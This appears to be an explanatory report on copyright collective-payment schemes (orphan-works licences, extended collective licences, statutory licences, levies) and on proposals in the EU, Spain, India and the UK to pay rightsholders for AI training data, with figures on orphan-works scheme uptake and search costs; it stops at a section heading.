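# Paying for AI training data: lessons from orphan-works schemes, collective licences and copying levies

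## What is collective payment for copyright, and what forms does it take?

Collective payment for copyright is an arrangement in which one body collects money for the use of many works and shares it among their owners. Radio stations pay for songs this way, as do schools that photocopy textbook chapters. In some countries, people who buy a blank disc or a phone also pay this way, because the price includes a small charge for the music they may copy onto it. The oldest of these arrangements date from the nineteenth century. Governments, creators' groups and some AI companies now propose something similar for works used to train AI systems, and the older arrangements are the closest precedents.

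Copyright gives the owner of a book, song or photograph the right to allow or forbid copying. This rightsholder is often a publisher or record label, not the author, so money paid to rightsholders does not necessarily reach the people who made the work. The intermediary in collective payment is usually a collecting society, also called a collective management organisation, which licenses works for many rightsholders, collects the fees and shares them out. A well-known example is ASCAP, which licenses public performances of songs in the United States.

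### Why a worthwhile use may never happen

Most permissions don't need a collecting society. A film company that wants to adapt a novel writes to the rightsholder, and the two agree a price. This becomes difficult when a use needs thousands of permissions and each is worth little. Somebody has to find every rightsholder, write to them, wait for a reply and settle terms, and that work costs about as much for a forgotten pamphlet as for a bestseller. Economists call these expenses transaction costs.

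In a hypothetical example, a county archive wants to put 5,000 old pamphlets online. Having each pamphlet online is worth £10 to the archive, or £50,000 in all, and every rightsholder would gladly accept £3, so both sides would gain from a deal. But finding and bargaining with each rightsholder takes two hours of staff time at £15 an hour, which comes to £30 a pamphlet and £150,000 for the collection. The archive would lose £100,000 even if every rightsholder charged nothing, so it drops the project. If a collecting society could license the whole collection at once for £20,000, with £15,000 going to the rightsholders and £5,000 covering its own costs, the archive would come out £30,000 ahead and the rightsholders would receive £15,000 instead of nothing.

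Real searches can take longer than two hours. Stratton (2011), in *Seeking New Landscapes*, tested the process for the British Library on 140 books, ten from each decade between 1870 and 2010. Checking a book's copyright status, tracing the rightsholder and asking for permission took four hours on average. At that rate, one researcher would need more than 1,000 years to clear 500,000 books. Of the books for which the team sought permission, rightsholders granted it for 17% and withheld it for 26%. Nobody replied for another 26%, and the team could not find contact details for the remaining 31%. The sample is small. More than half of it came from outside mainstream publishing, so a list of recent commercial titles would surely do better.

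Getting permission can be difficult even when no owner is missing. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in *Orphan Works and Mass Digitization* (2015) that permission for very large scanning projects is essentially impossible to obtain because there are so many people to ask. The Kluwer Copyright Blog, in *Report by the US Copyright Office on Orphan Works and Mass Digitization* (2015), added that asking everyone in advance will often cost more than the use is worth, even if the user can identify and locate every rightsholder. One work can also have several rightsholders. A recorded song may involve a composer, a lyricist, a publisher, a performer and a label, and the pictures in a book may belong to someone other than the owner of the text.

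When getting permission costs more than the use is worth, users either give up or copy without it. In *Collective Management*, Gervais and Finlay (2026) describe both outcomes and present voluntary collective licensing as the remedy. Their paper comes from a licensing body with a stake in that remedy, though the cost comparison does not depend on who makes it.

The cost of licensing each work depends on how ownership is spread. One contract with a photo agency can cover millions of pictures, so the cost per picture is close to nothing. How ownership is spread also explains much of the disagreement over AI. In comments collected in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), the agency Getty Images maintained that developers can readily license large quantities of material for training. Meta answered that deals with individual rightsholders would cover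 only a tiny fraction of what its models need, and that nobody could trace who wrote things like internet reviews. Both claims can be true because they concern different works.

Better records can also reduce the cost. Stratton compared the manual search with ARROW, a network of European rights databases, which took under five minutes a title and led to the same clearance result in 92% of cases. Even after a quick search, though, a rightsholder may still not reply. Where transaction costs are high, that is a reason to find a cheaper way of asking or paying, but it does not by itself show that copying should be free. Authors' and publishers' groups made this point to the Copyright Office, arguing that a copier should not escape liability by copying too many works to count.

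### The instruments

An orphan work is a work still in copyright whose rightsholder nobody can identify or find. Anyone who wants to use it has no one to ask for permission, but the rightsholder may turn up later and sue. The UK government described the result as value lost to society. Countries that license such works generally require a diligent, documented search for the rightsholder first. The Intellectual Property Office reported in *Developing an evidence base on orphan works* (2013) that in Canada, India and Japan a central authority then grants the licence and sets the fee case by case. In 2015 the U.S. Copyright Office instead recommended requiring no licence. If the rightsholder appeared, a user who had searched in good faith would owe what a willing buyer and a willing seller would have agreed beforehand.

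Collective licences can help the archive with 5,000 pamphlets, where searching work by work does not. In a voluntary collective licence, rightsholders authorise a society to act for them, and the society sells users access to everything it represents. *Pro-Copyright, Pro-AI* (Huss-Ekerhult and Baris, 2025) dates the first such agreement for photocopying to Sweden in 1973, between a collecting society and the Ministry of Education. Huss-Ekerhult and Baris both work for the international federation of these societies. Members keep a good deal of control, and at the Copyright Clearance Center in the United States some set the price of each work themselves. But a society cannot license the works of people who never joined, and that leaves out nearly all orphan works.

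An extended collective licence removes that limit. The society still negotiates with users, but by law its agreement also covers rightsholders in the same category who never joined. Nordic countries introduced these licences, and other countries have since adopted them. Usually, the society must already represent a substantial number of the rightsholders concerned, which gives some assurance that rightsholders in a similar position to the non-members would accept the price. Non-members can normally withdraw their works from the licence by giving notice. The society must pay members and non-members on equal terms.

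Under a statutory licence, also called a compulsory licence, the law lets anyone who meets certain conditions use a work for a regulated fee, and the rightsholder cannot refuse. The statute need not set the fee itself. In Switzerland, according to Huss-Ekerhult and Baris, the collecting society and users' associations negotiate the tariff, and a federal commission then approves it. The American version dates from 1909, when Congress feared a monopoly in player-piano rolls. In support of reforming it a century later, the Senate reasoned that if services had to negotiate song by song, transaction costs would leave only a limited amount of music worth licensing. The U.S. Copyright Office has long wanted to reserve such licences for cases where the market cannot work, partly because they are hard to undo once industries have built themselves around them.

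A levy is a charge on a product or service that pays for copying nobody could license one use at a time. It is not tied to any particular work. Rightsholders cannot monitor what people copy at home, so the maker or importer of the device pays the levy and passes the charge on to the buyer, even if the buyer never copies anything. Germany developed the model for photocopying. Some countries also charge copy shops, libraries and universities, either a flat fee per machine or an amount per copy.

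The last instrument, the text-and-data-mining exception, involves no payment. It lets people copy works without permission in order to find patterns in them by automated analysis. In the European Union, rightsholders may opt out, after which permission is needed again. Opting out can be hard. A common method is robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator lists the pages that automated visitors should not access, but it works only if the visitors comply. A writer whose article is on someone else's site cannot edit the file. Huss-Ekerhult and Baris also doubt that the exception covers training generative AI where rightsholders could have sold a licence. That reading favours the societies they represent, and the courts have yet to settle the question.

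| Instrument | Who consents | Who may refuse | Who sets the price | Who receives unclaimed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orphan-works licence | A public authority, in place of the missing rightsholder | The authority | The authority, often case by case | Depends on national law |
| Voluntary collective licence | Each rightsholder, by joining a society | Any rightsholder, by staying out | The society and the user, or the member | Depends on the society's rules |
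| Extended collective licence | The society, for members and non-members | Usually any rightsholder, by opting out | The society and the user | Non-members have an equal claim; if they never make it, national law or the society's rules decide |
| Statutory licence | Legislators | No rightsholder | Legislators, a tribunal, or the two sides under supervision | Depends on the statute and the rules of the body that collects |
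| Levy | Legislators | No rightsholder | Government, or negotiators under its supervision | Depends on national law and the society's rules |
| Text-and-data-mining exception with opt-out | Legislators, until the rightsholder opts out | Any rightsholder, by opting out | Nobody; the use is free | Nobody; there is no money |

Much of the table depends on how each system treats a rightsholder who stays silent. Under ordinary copyright, silence counts as refusal. Under an extended collective licence, it counts as consent in return for a fee, and under the mining exception, it counts as consent without payment. A rightsholder who opts out of an extended licence therefore gives up a payment in order to bargain alone, while one who opts out of the mining exception has no payment to lose.

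The answers vary most in the last column. Unmatched royalties are money that a society has collected for a use but cannot connect to a rightsholder. The society can hold the money in case somebody claims it, share it among the rightsholders it has already found, or spend it on something else (many societies already deduct sums for cultural and social purposes). The choice affects how hard anyone looks for the missing rightsholders. If unmatched royalties go to existing members who also run the society, those members gain a little from every search that fails.

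### Three yardsticks

Three measures make it possible to compare schemes as different as these. Overhead is the share of the money collected that goes on running the scheme. Uptake is how many eligible users or rightsholders take part. The payout rate is the share of the money collected that reaches identified rightsholders:

payout rate = money paid to identified rightsholders ÷ money collected from users

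In the invented example, the society collects £20,000 from the archive and spends £5,000, so its overhead is 25%. Suppose it finds the rightsholders of only 3,000 of the 5,000 pamphlets and pays them £3 per pamphlet. They receive £9,000, a payout rate of 45%, and the other £6,000 is unmatched. If 200 archives could buy the same licence and eight do, uptake among users is 4%.

A levy on every phone sold could reach almost every buyer at little cost but still have a poor payout rate, because nobody knows which works the buyers copied. A scheme that requires a careful search for each rightsholder may instead put users off before they pay anything.

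Both measures are incomplete. Overhead counts only what the scheme itself spends, not the hours applicants put into a diligent search, which tend to reduce uptake instead. The payout rate depends on when it is measured, because societies often pay out money a year or more after collecting it. A fair figure therefore tracks one year's collections to a stated later date. The rate also covers only payments to the rightsholder, not how much a publisher or label then passes on to the author.

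### What training does with a work

An AI model that writes text is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. To train the model, a developer gathers an enormous collection of writing, filters out the poor material, and converts the rest into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. Software then runs through the collection. At each point the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the software shifts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. After many repetitions, the model can continue text that was not in the collection. Developers train models for images, sound and video on similar principles.

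The collections used to train AI models are huge. In a 2022 example that the U.S. Copyright Office cites, Google researchers trained a model on more than two billion documents, including four million books. Developers copy the works when they gather and prepare the collection, and again during training. The resulting weights reflect patterns across the whole collection, although models can sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word. When the Office reported in May 2025, dozens of American lawsuits were under way over whether any of this copying requires permission or payment.

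## Who proposes to pay for AI training data, and how would each plan work?

AI companies have little reason to pay for what they may lawfully take for free, so any plan for a training fund depends on whether training legally requires permission. At the end of 2026, this was unsettled in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and India. Most recent rulings have favoured developers, but some have gone against them over particular products.

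### Does training need permission?

American developers rely on fair use, a doctrine that lets people copy without permission when a court finds the use fair. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much was copied and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025 two federal judges in California applied this test to generative AI in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, both found training fair where the model does not substantially reproduce the works. They considered the copying transformative, meaning it served a new purpose. Neither decision binds other courts, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright and AI Collide* (2025) noted, and the parties in *Bartz* settled.

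In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had built an AI search tool for lawyers. ROSS had developed the tool from material derived from headnotes, the short summaries in which Thomson Reuters' editors explain points of law in judgments. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* described the decision as the first American appellate ruling on AI training and fair use. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held that copyright protected the headnotes and that ROSS's use was not fair. ROSS had used them for much the same purpose as Thomson Reuters and hoped to compete directly with it. The judge called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The ruling binds trial courts only in the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware,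 New Jersey and Pennsylvania. A general-purpose chatbot is also much less obviously a substitute for any one work in its training data.

Publishers are arguing in New York that ChatGPT competes with them. Their case combines more than a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of the Authors Guild and the New York Times. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that in September the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide on fair use without a trial, and that Stein later accepted 56 briefs from outside groups. The publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) counted the US government among OpenAI's supporters. In California, where music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics, the judge called the company's fair-use arguments "slippery",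 Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has not yet ruled on whether the text-and-data-mining exception, which applies to works that a company can lawfully access, covers training generative AI. Its first case on the subject comes from Hungary, where Like Company, which runs news sites, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the court, whose judges are free to disagree with him. He thinks the exception generally allows training, according to the court's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026). But he offered this view only for completeness, and advised the judges not to answer the questions about training because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He also warned in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on hypothetical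 matters were provisional.

Szpunar was stricter about chatbots that look up an article and answer from it. In his view, whether such a chatbot infringes the publisher's rights depends on whether it got around a barrier such as a paywall and whether its answer repeats more than the article's facts. An answer can infringe if it repeats the article's expression so recognisably that nobody needs the original.

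Even if the judges follow this advice, training in Europe will still carry some risk. A Munich court found that ChatGPT infringed copyright by storing song lyrics in the model and reproducing them. The opt-out also causes trouble because, according to the first part of Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, there is no standard machine-readable format for opting out, and courts in Germany, the Netherlands and Hungary have disagreed about what counts as valid.

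The UK's copyright exception for data mining covers only non-commercial research, so a company that trains a commercial model in Britain appears to need permission. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy. According to Hollich's *AI, Copyright, and the Commons*, the court's reason was that the model does not store copies of works. Getty had dropped its claim about training for lack of evidence that the training took place in Britain. British copyright may therefore do little to restrict a model that a developer trains abroad and sells to British customers, which helps explain why some of the plans below charge for selling a model as well as training it.

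India has the clearest ruling in developers' favour, though it is preliminary. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI for training on its articles and asked for an injunction while the case went on. On 24 July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused. Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, reported that Bansal provisionally considered the training to fall under fair dealing, India's list of permitted uses. Bansal also thought it "economically unviable" to develop a language model if training required licences from many sources. ANI has appealed, arguing that fair dealing is narrower than American fair use. In September the court asked OpenAI to reply, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026).

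### The European Parliament's voluntary licences

Where developers may train for free, rightsholders will be paid only if legislators require payment or companies see an advantage in paying. The plans differ most in how far they let rightsholders refuse the use of their works.

The European Parliament wants rightsholders to remain free to refuse AI training. In *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a resolution passed on 10 March by 460 votes to 71 with 88 abstentions, it asked the European Commission to help set up voluntary collective licences in each sector. For example, a music publishers' society and a newspaper society could each negotiate a price with an AI company for the use of their members' works. Rightsholders could opt out of training in one of a few standard formats, and the EU's Intellectual Property Office would keep a list of the opt-outs. Parliament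 also opposed letting AI companies buy one global licence for a flat-rate payment. The resolution is not binding, and only the Commission can propose EU legislation.

Societies can already offer such licences, and a few do. The Swedish music society STIM announced one in September 2025, and the Copyright Clearance Center has one in the United States. But such licences were still rare in the EU, according to answers to a 2025 questionnaire from the EU Council, which represents the member governments. Deals between individual companies are more common. A British Film Institute study counted more than 79 worldwide between March 2023 and February 2025. These deals mostly suit companies with large catalogues and large budgets.

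In *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing* (2026), Open Future, a European think tank that campaigns for shared access to knowledge, attributes the lack of collective deals to bargaining power. It argues that developers have had little incentive to buy licences while training on public web pages carries little legal risk. The resolution calls for voluntary licences about four times but does not specify who would pay, on what basis or to whom.

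Members did propose strengthening the rightsholders' position. If a developer failed to disclose its training data fully, courts would presume that it had used a claimant's works, and the developer would have to prove otherwise. Authors would then not have to prove what a private dataset contains. But the same resolution accepts that the mining exception applies to training. Under that exception, using a work is lawful unless its owner has opted out, so proof that a company trained on a novel doesn't by itself entitle the novelist to anything. The presumption would mainly help people who had opted out properly and those whose works appeared in a model's answers.

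Members also asked the Commission to look into immediate payment for past uses, which would not depend on a licence for future training.

### Spain's extended licence

In November 2024 Spain's government published a draft royal decree for an extended collective licence for generative AI, intended to reach rightsholders whom voluntary licences leave out. Spain was the first EU country to attempt this. Developers would have paid under agreements with collecting societies. The government withdrew the draft two months later, after authors' organisations strongly opposed it.

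Collecting societies had been more enthusiastic about the general idea. Those that answered the EU Council's questionnaire preferred extended licences, according to the second part of Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*. The societies would sign the agreements and collect the fees, so they may judge such a scheme differently from the authors it would bind.

The design also fitted badly with EU law. A national licence can't override the mining exception, so it can apply only where the exception does not. For a novelist, it would work like this:

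1. If she does nothing, the exception lets developers train on her books for free, and the national licence owes her nothing.
2. If she opts out of the exception, developers need permission again, and the licence can now supply it on her behalf, for a fee.
3. If she wants no AI company to use her books at all, she has to opt out a second time, from the licence.

Only people who had opted out would be paid. Someone who opted out because she objected to AI, not because she wanted a fee, would be enrolled in a licensing scheme as a result. An EU-wide law could fix this by changing the copyright exception, but a single government can't.

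Withdrawal was another difficulty. The draft gave developers ten working days to "cease using" a work after its owner opted out. A developer can easily delete a work from a dataset, but a finished model has no separate file for each work, and removing one work's influence may require training the model again. It was therefore unclear what a developer should do about a model already on sale. The licence would also have been valid only in Spain, so a developer training across borders would have needed others elsewhere. And a developer that had already signed direct deals with publishers might have paid twice for the same works.

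### India's blanket licence

An Indian government committee has proposed letting developers train on every work they have lawfully accessed, with no right for creators to opt out. The committee, under the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade, which is responsible for copyright, published the plan in December 2025 in the first part of a working paper on generative AI. It rejected both the free exception that technology companies favoured and the voluntary licences that creators wanted. According to *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025) by IP Helpdesk, an EU advice service, a developer would owe nothing while building a model. Once it commercialised the product, it would pay a fixed percentage of its global gross revenue into a central pool and file a form listing the datasets it had used.

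A new non-profit designated by the government, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT), would collect and distribute the money. Creators outside any collecting society could claim from it. Open Future's *India proposes "One Nation One License One Payment"* (2025) notes that rightsholders would have to register their works to receive royalties. Registration would spare CRCAT from searching for owners, but the blanket licence also covers unregistered works, so a poet who has never heard of the scheme would lose the right to refuse and receive no income. Orphan works would also be licensed without payment, because nobody is available to register them.

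This is a form of statutory licence, like the one that has applied to American songwriters' work since 1909, but the fee would be triggered differently. Someone who records a song under the American licence knows which song it is and owes money for that song. An AI company would owe one sum for everything it had ever trained on, and CRCAT would then have to decide how much of it to allocate to a film script and how much to a cookery blog.

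The plan was still only a committee's proposal in July 2026, when the Delhi High Court ruled on ANI's request. The committee had not decided whether existing law already allowed training. If the court's initial view survives the appeal, Indian legislators would be asking companies to pay for something they can legally do for free, so the companies would have less reason to accept the plan. If ANI wins, a blanket licence would spare developers from negotiating with every publisher in the country.

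### Open Future's charge on selling access

Open Future published a more detailed mechanism on 10 November 2026, in response to a Commission consultation. It builds on *Beyond AI and copyright* (Keller, 2025), which treated AI as a threat to the wider supply of public information and gave less weight to individual authors' rights. Open Future presents its plan as following a call for a European content levy that the French developer Mistral made earlier in 2026. It consulted Mistral and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs, among other stakeholders, but takes sole responsibility for the plan.

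Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes that any company selling access in the EU to a model trained on publicly available content pay a percentage of its EU revenue from that access. This would apply wherever the company was based or had trained the model. The money would go into a single EU fund. In return, rightsholders could no longer opt publicly available works out of training. They could still keep works outside the mechanism by putting them behind a paywall or login, and could then license them separately or refuse. The mechanism would not change the rules for chatbots that look up articles to answer a question.

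Putting work behind a paywall to keep AI companies out may be reasonable for a newspaper with subscribers. A photographer who gets work because people see her pictures online would have to choose between leaving them open to AI companies and hiding them from clients. A freelance writer may have no choice, since the website's owner decides whether there is a paywall.

Most of the fund would go to rightsholders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers, who could not sign their claims away. The guarantee is meant to fix a problem in many older schemes, where the money goes no further than a publisher or label. A fixed share would go to institutions that look after public material, such as libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters. This goes some way towards paying for the benefit of the whole public, though it stops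 short of a data dividend. India's plan would pay only rightsholders, which Open Future criticised.

Companies that do research or release models under open-source licences would owe nothing, unless someone sold access to the model. Open Future has not settled the exact limits of this exemption, how large the shares would be, or how to count use when the law treats a company as supplying access. The last question probably concerns companies that build a model into another product without selling access to it separately.

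A charge on sales is attractive because a company can't avoid it by training in another country, and nobody has to record each copy made during training. Open Future also argues that the value of training data only becomes visible once a product is on the market. Writing on copyright, Martin Senftleben raised a related concern about charging developers before they have earned anything.

The choice between worldwide and local revenue matters as much. If a developer earned $10 billion a year, $2 billion of it from the EU, and India and the EU both set their rate at 1%, India's plan would cost the developer $100 million, however little it earned in India, and Open Future's would cost it $20 million. If ten countries copied India's plan at that rate, they would together take 10% of the developer's worldwide revenue, compared with at most 1% under Open Future's. A worldwide base is therefore likely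 to cause friction as soon as a second country adopts it, unless governments agree to divide the revenue.

### Southampton's creative sovereignty levy

Three researchers at the University of Southampton have designed a UK levy that would charge companies both for training and for selling. In *Creative Sovereignty as National Security*, Javanshir, Sackley and Irvine (2026) propose that the law first declare commercial training without a licence to be infringement. A developer that didn't agree a licence directly with rightsholders would then pay the levy by default.

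They illustrate the scheme with an imaginary company that trains a music generator on recordings and scores, many of them British. The company reports the types and volumes of copyrighted material to an independent auditor and pays a charge for the training run based on factors such as computing power and dataset size. Six months later it trains the model further on new British releases and pays again. Once it sells subscriptions, it also pays according to the volume and commercial value of what the model produces. Works it has already licensed directly don't count towards either charge. Small developers and non-commercial uses would fall below the thresholds. Companies that refused to comply could face fines, lose government contracts or have their products restricted in the UK.

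A rightsholder could bargain under this plan but couldn't in practice refuse, since a developer that failed to reach a deal would pay the levy instead. The levy would also affect the price of direct deals. If using a record label's catalogue cost £1 million under the levy, a developer would have little reason to pay the label £3 million for the same recordings. It might pay extra for something the levy doesn't provide, such as clean, well-labelled files. The levy rate could set the price for most of the market, which would make the body that sets it very powerful.

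That body would be an independent trust, acting as an umbrella for existing collecting societies. It would negotiate rates and distribute the money, while a separate organisation did the audits. Javanshir and colleagues would reserve trustee seats for smaller creators and require rules on conflicts of interest.

It is less clear whom the trustees would serve. Javanshir and colleagues say in one place that the trustees owe their duty to rightsholders, and in another that they owe it to creative workers. A record label is a rightsholder and a session drummer usually isn't, so a trustee would sometimes have to choose between them. The trustees could also fund music venues or training programmes instead of paying individual royalties, and part of the money would go to auditing and rights databases. A trust might therefore do useful work and still have a low payout rate.

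Australia has a newer proposal, separate from the fund AI companies have offered there. UNSW's *Copyright Plus proposes a fairer deal for creators* (2026) introduced this framework on 28 October as a way to treat Australian creators more fairly "without turning back the clock on AI".

### The treaty limit on compulsory plans

Copyright treaties limit how far governments can remove the right to refuse. Under the three-step test in the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, a country may allow copying without permission only in certain special cases. The copying must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests.

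A licence to train on nearly everything does not look like a special case. A World Trade Organization panel has read similar wording as requiring exceptions to be clearly defined and narrow. But exceptions for private copying affect enormous numbers of works and have survived, so a precise definition of the permitted use may be enough. The second condition is easier to meet. One novel contributes so little to a dataset of millions of works that its training fee would be tiny, and training on it need not interfere with the ordinary market for novels. This argument is weaker if the licence also covers the model's output, which may compete directly with the novel.

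Payment helps with the third condition because fair compensation reduces the harm to authors. Senftleben thinks that even a broad exception could pass if the payment is adequate and authors can still opt out. Szpunar concluded that the EU's existing exception, which lets rightsholders opt out, meets all three conditions. But India's plan has no opt-out, and under Open Future's plan a paywall is the only way out. According to Wolters Kluwer's analysis, a statutory licence narrow enough to pass the test would be too narrow to give developers much legal certainty. That may be too pessimistic about a licence limited to training, though developers would still bear the risk that a model repeats a protected work in its answers.

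The table sets each plan that has a worked-out design beside the older instrument it most resembles.

| Plan | Older instrument | Who pays, and on what | Who may refuse | Who receives the money | Who administers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament | Voluntary collective licence | AI providers, on terms negotiated by sector | Any rightsholder | Rightsholders who take part | Collecting societies; the EU's Intellectual Property Office lists refusals |
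| Spain (withdrawn) | Extended collective licence | AI developers, under agreements with societies | Any rightsholder, by opting out | Members and non-members | Collecting societies |
| India | Statutory licence | Developers with commercial products, on worldwide gross revenue | No rightsholder | Rightsholders who register their works | CRCAT |
| Open Future | Levy combined with a statutory licence | Companies selling model access, on EU revenue from it | No rightsholder, except by restricting access to the work | Authors, performers and other rightsholders; libraries, archives and similar institutions | One EU fund, paying rightsholders through collecting societies |
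| Southampton | Statutory licence and levy, with direct deals as an alternative | Large developers and deployers, on training runs and high-volume use | No rightsholder, though any may negotiate | Rightsholders and the UK creative sector | An independent trust, with a separate auditor |

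## Why did orphan-works schemes license so few works?

India's blanket licence would pay nothing for orphan works. Britain, by contrast, has since October 2014 let anyone pay in advance to use an orphan work, and the government holds the money in case the rightsholder comes forward. In its first four and a half years the scheme licensed 828 works, and no rightsholder claimed any of the money. A European Union scheme that began in Britain on the same day required no advance payment, but few institutions used that one either.

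### How the two schemes work

Suppose a local museum wants to put a 1950s photograph on its website and can't tell who took it. The Intellectual Property Office's *Orphan works licensing scheme overview for applicants* sets out what it must do to get a UK licence:

1. The museum carries out a diligent search for whoever owns the copyright and writes a report of the sources it checked.
2. It applies online to the office, which is the government body responsible for copyright. The application fee is £20 for one work and rises to £80 for 30, the most that one application can cover.
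3. The office checks the search and aims to reply within ten working days.
4. The museum pays a licence fee. For non-commercial use this is 10p a work. For commercial use, the office looks at what similar works cost on the open market.
5. The office puts the licence fee in a separate account and lists the work on a public register.

The licence lasts up to seven years and is valid only in the UK. Renewing it requires an up-to-date search and another payment. The regulations, published online by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, give a returning rightsholder eight years to claim a sum equal to the licence fee. After that, the office must put the money towards the cost of the scheme and may spend any surplus on social, cultural and educational activities. A rightsholder who comes forward later gets whatever the office considers reasonable.

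The EU scheme is an exception to copyright, so nobody issues a licence. It is open to libraries, museums, archives, educational establishments and public broadcasters, according to the European Commission's *Report on the application of the "Orphan Works Directive" 2012/28/EU* (2022). The institution searches for the rightsholder in the sources on its country's official list, which has 25 entries in Finland and 229 in Germany. If the search fails, it registers the work in a central database and may publish it online across the EU for non-commercial purposes. A rightsholder who later comes forward can end the work's orphan status and claim fair compensation for past use. Otherwise the institution pays nothing.

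The museum with the 1950s photograph could not use this exception, which covers photographs only when they appear inside another work, such as a magazine. British institutions lost the exception at the end of 2020, when the UK left the EU's legal system.

### How many works they covered

The Intellectual Property Office's *Management of copyright (Orphan Works and Extended Collective licensing)* (2020), a review of the scheme's first years, reports £21,571.77 in licence fees for 828 works, or about 186 works a year. Before the launch, the office's *Orphan Works* (2014) had forecast 1,500 to 3,000 a year. *Orphan Works, Mass-Digitisation of Cultural Heritage, and Licensing Barriers* (Korn, Kheria and Terras, 2026) found that by late 2024 the register had 1,832 entries and the fees had reached £53,744.36. The register includes withdrawn applications, so the number of licensed works is somewhat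 lower.

The EU's orphan works database held 18,649 works in June 2020. British institutions had registered 61% of them, and those entries were removed when the UK left. In October 2022 the database held 7,597 works and had 122 registered users. Wolters Kluwer's *The Orphan Works Directive is broken but the Commission won't fix it!* gives 6,031 works for March 2023, though this count may omit records that institutions were still editing.

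Most of the UK's 11,368 entries in the database came from one magazine. The British Library digitised all 239 issues of *Spare Rib*, a feminist monthly that ran from 1972 to 1993, and found about 11,400 orphan works in them, 57% of the content. Without *Spare Rib*, British institutions would probably have registered a few hundred works at most, so the exception was hardly more popular than the licence. The library took the archive offline when the exception ended.

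Both totals are tiny beside the estimated number of orphan works, but that estimate is rough. In 2014 officials calculated that British archives held about 91 million. About 56 million of those were newspaper issues, the midpoint between a low estimate that 4% of issues were orphans and a high estimate of 95%. The low estimate would have made the total about 39 million, and the high one about 141 million. For the EU, Wolters Kluwer cites a 2001 estimate of up to 1.25 billion orphan periodicals.

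A scheme that licenses works one at a time could never have covered 91 million of them. Even at the rate officials forecast, that would take at least 30,000 years. It is fairer to judge the UK scheme against the forecast, and it licensed about an eighth as many works as the low end of that forecast.

Officials had based the forecast on Canada, whose Copyright Board dealt with 421 applications for 12,640 works between 1991 and 2009. They took this as about 750 works a year, then doubled it for the low estimate and quadrupled it for the high one, mainly because the UK would also license unpublished works. The UK received more applications than Canada had, about 38 a year compared with about 22, according to figures in the Intellectual Property Office's *Orphan works licenses in the UK* (2020). But the average British application covered about five works, and the average Canadian one covered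 30. British applications were limited to 30 works each, so they could have matched the Canadian average only if every one had been full.

Use of the Canadian scheme has been modest lately too. Korn and colleagues counted 40 licences there between 2020 and 2025, and the older figures they found for Hungary and Japan were similar or lower, though one licence can cover many works. Slow paperwork can't be the main reason, because Britain's scheme had an online form and a ten-day target and still attracted few works. Canada's scheme was slow, with De Beer and Bouchard (2010) finding that the median decision took 47 days for non-commercial uses and 63 for commercial ones. IP Osgoode, a Canadian law school's intellectual property programme, also criticised its lack of an official application form.

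### What a search costs

For *Current Best Practices among Cultural Heritage Institutions* (2018), Stobo, Erickson and colleagues interviewed staff at 15 institutions in the UK, the Netherlands and Italy about the cost of a recent digitisation project. Other figures come from archives' submissions to the British government. A third set comes from CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, where Stobo, Patterson and colleagues tried to clear the rights to 432 items from the scrapbooks of the Scottish poet Edwin Morgan under the rules of both schemes.

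| Project | What the figure includes | Time or cost per item | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Library, 60 books | Searching | 3.9 hours | Intellectual Property Office |
| Imperial War Museum, artworks | Searching | About 3¾ hours | Intellectual Property Office |
| BBC, factual programmes | Searching and clearing rights | 6.5 hours for each hour of programme | Intellectual Property Office |
| British Film Institute, 5,169 films | Staff, resources and licences over four years | £55.17 | Stobo and colleagues |
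| British Library, literary material | Searching, clearing, staff training and discussion | Nearly 12 hours | Stobo and colleagues |
| Edwin Morgan scrapbooks, 54,000 items | Searching, projected for the whole collection | About half an hour | Korn and colleagues |

These figures measure slightly different things. The film institute's average covers every film it selected, including those that were out of copyright or that it owned, so clearing a difficult film must have cost more. The British Library's 12 hours include teaching staff about copyright. Earlier studies put the cost of clearing rights at between £3 and £77 a work. Even the fastest rate in the table is slow for a large collection. At half an hour each, the searches for the Morgan scrapbooks would take one person nearly 15 years.

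*Spare Rib* had 4,558 contributors, and the British Library used volunteers to help search for them. The volunteers were good at tracing people through their own networks. But the staff member Stobo and colleagues interviewed said that by the end, the time it took to manage the volunteers' work and check their decisions "was probably not worth it".

The museum with one photograph would spend £49 on the search, assuming three and a half hours of an archivist's time at the officials' figure of £14.01 an hour. The application costs £20 and the licence, whose fee is set aside for the photographer, costs 10p, so the total is about £69. If the museum applied for 30 photographs at once, the cost would fall to about £52 each, and the search would account for 95% of it. Abolishing the fees would therefore save a careful applicant very little.

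### Why institutions stayed away

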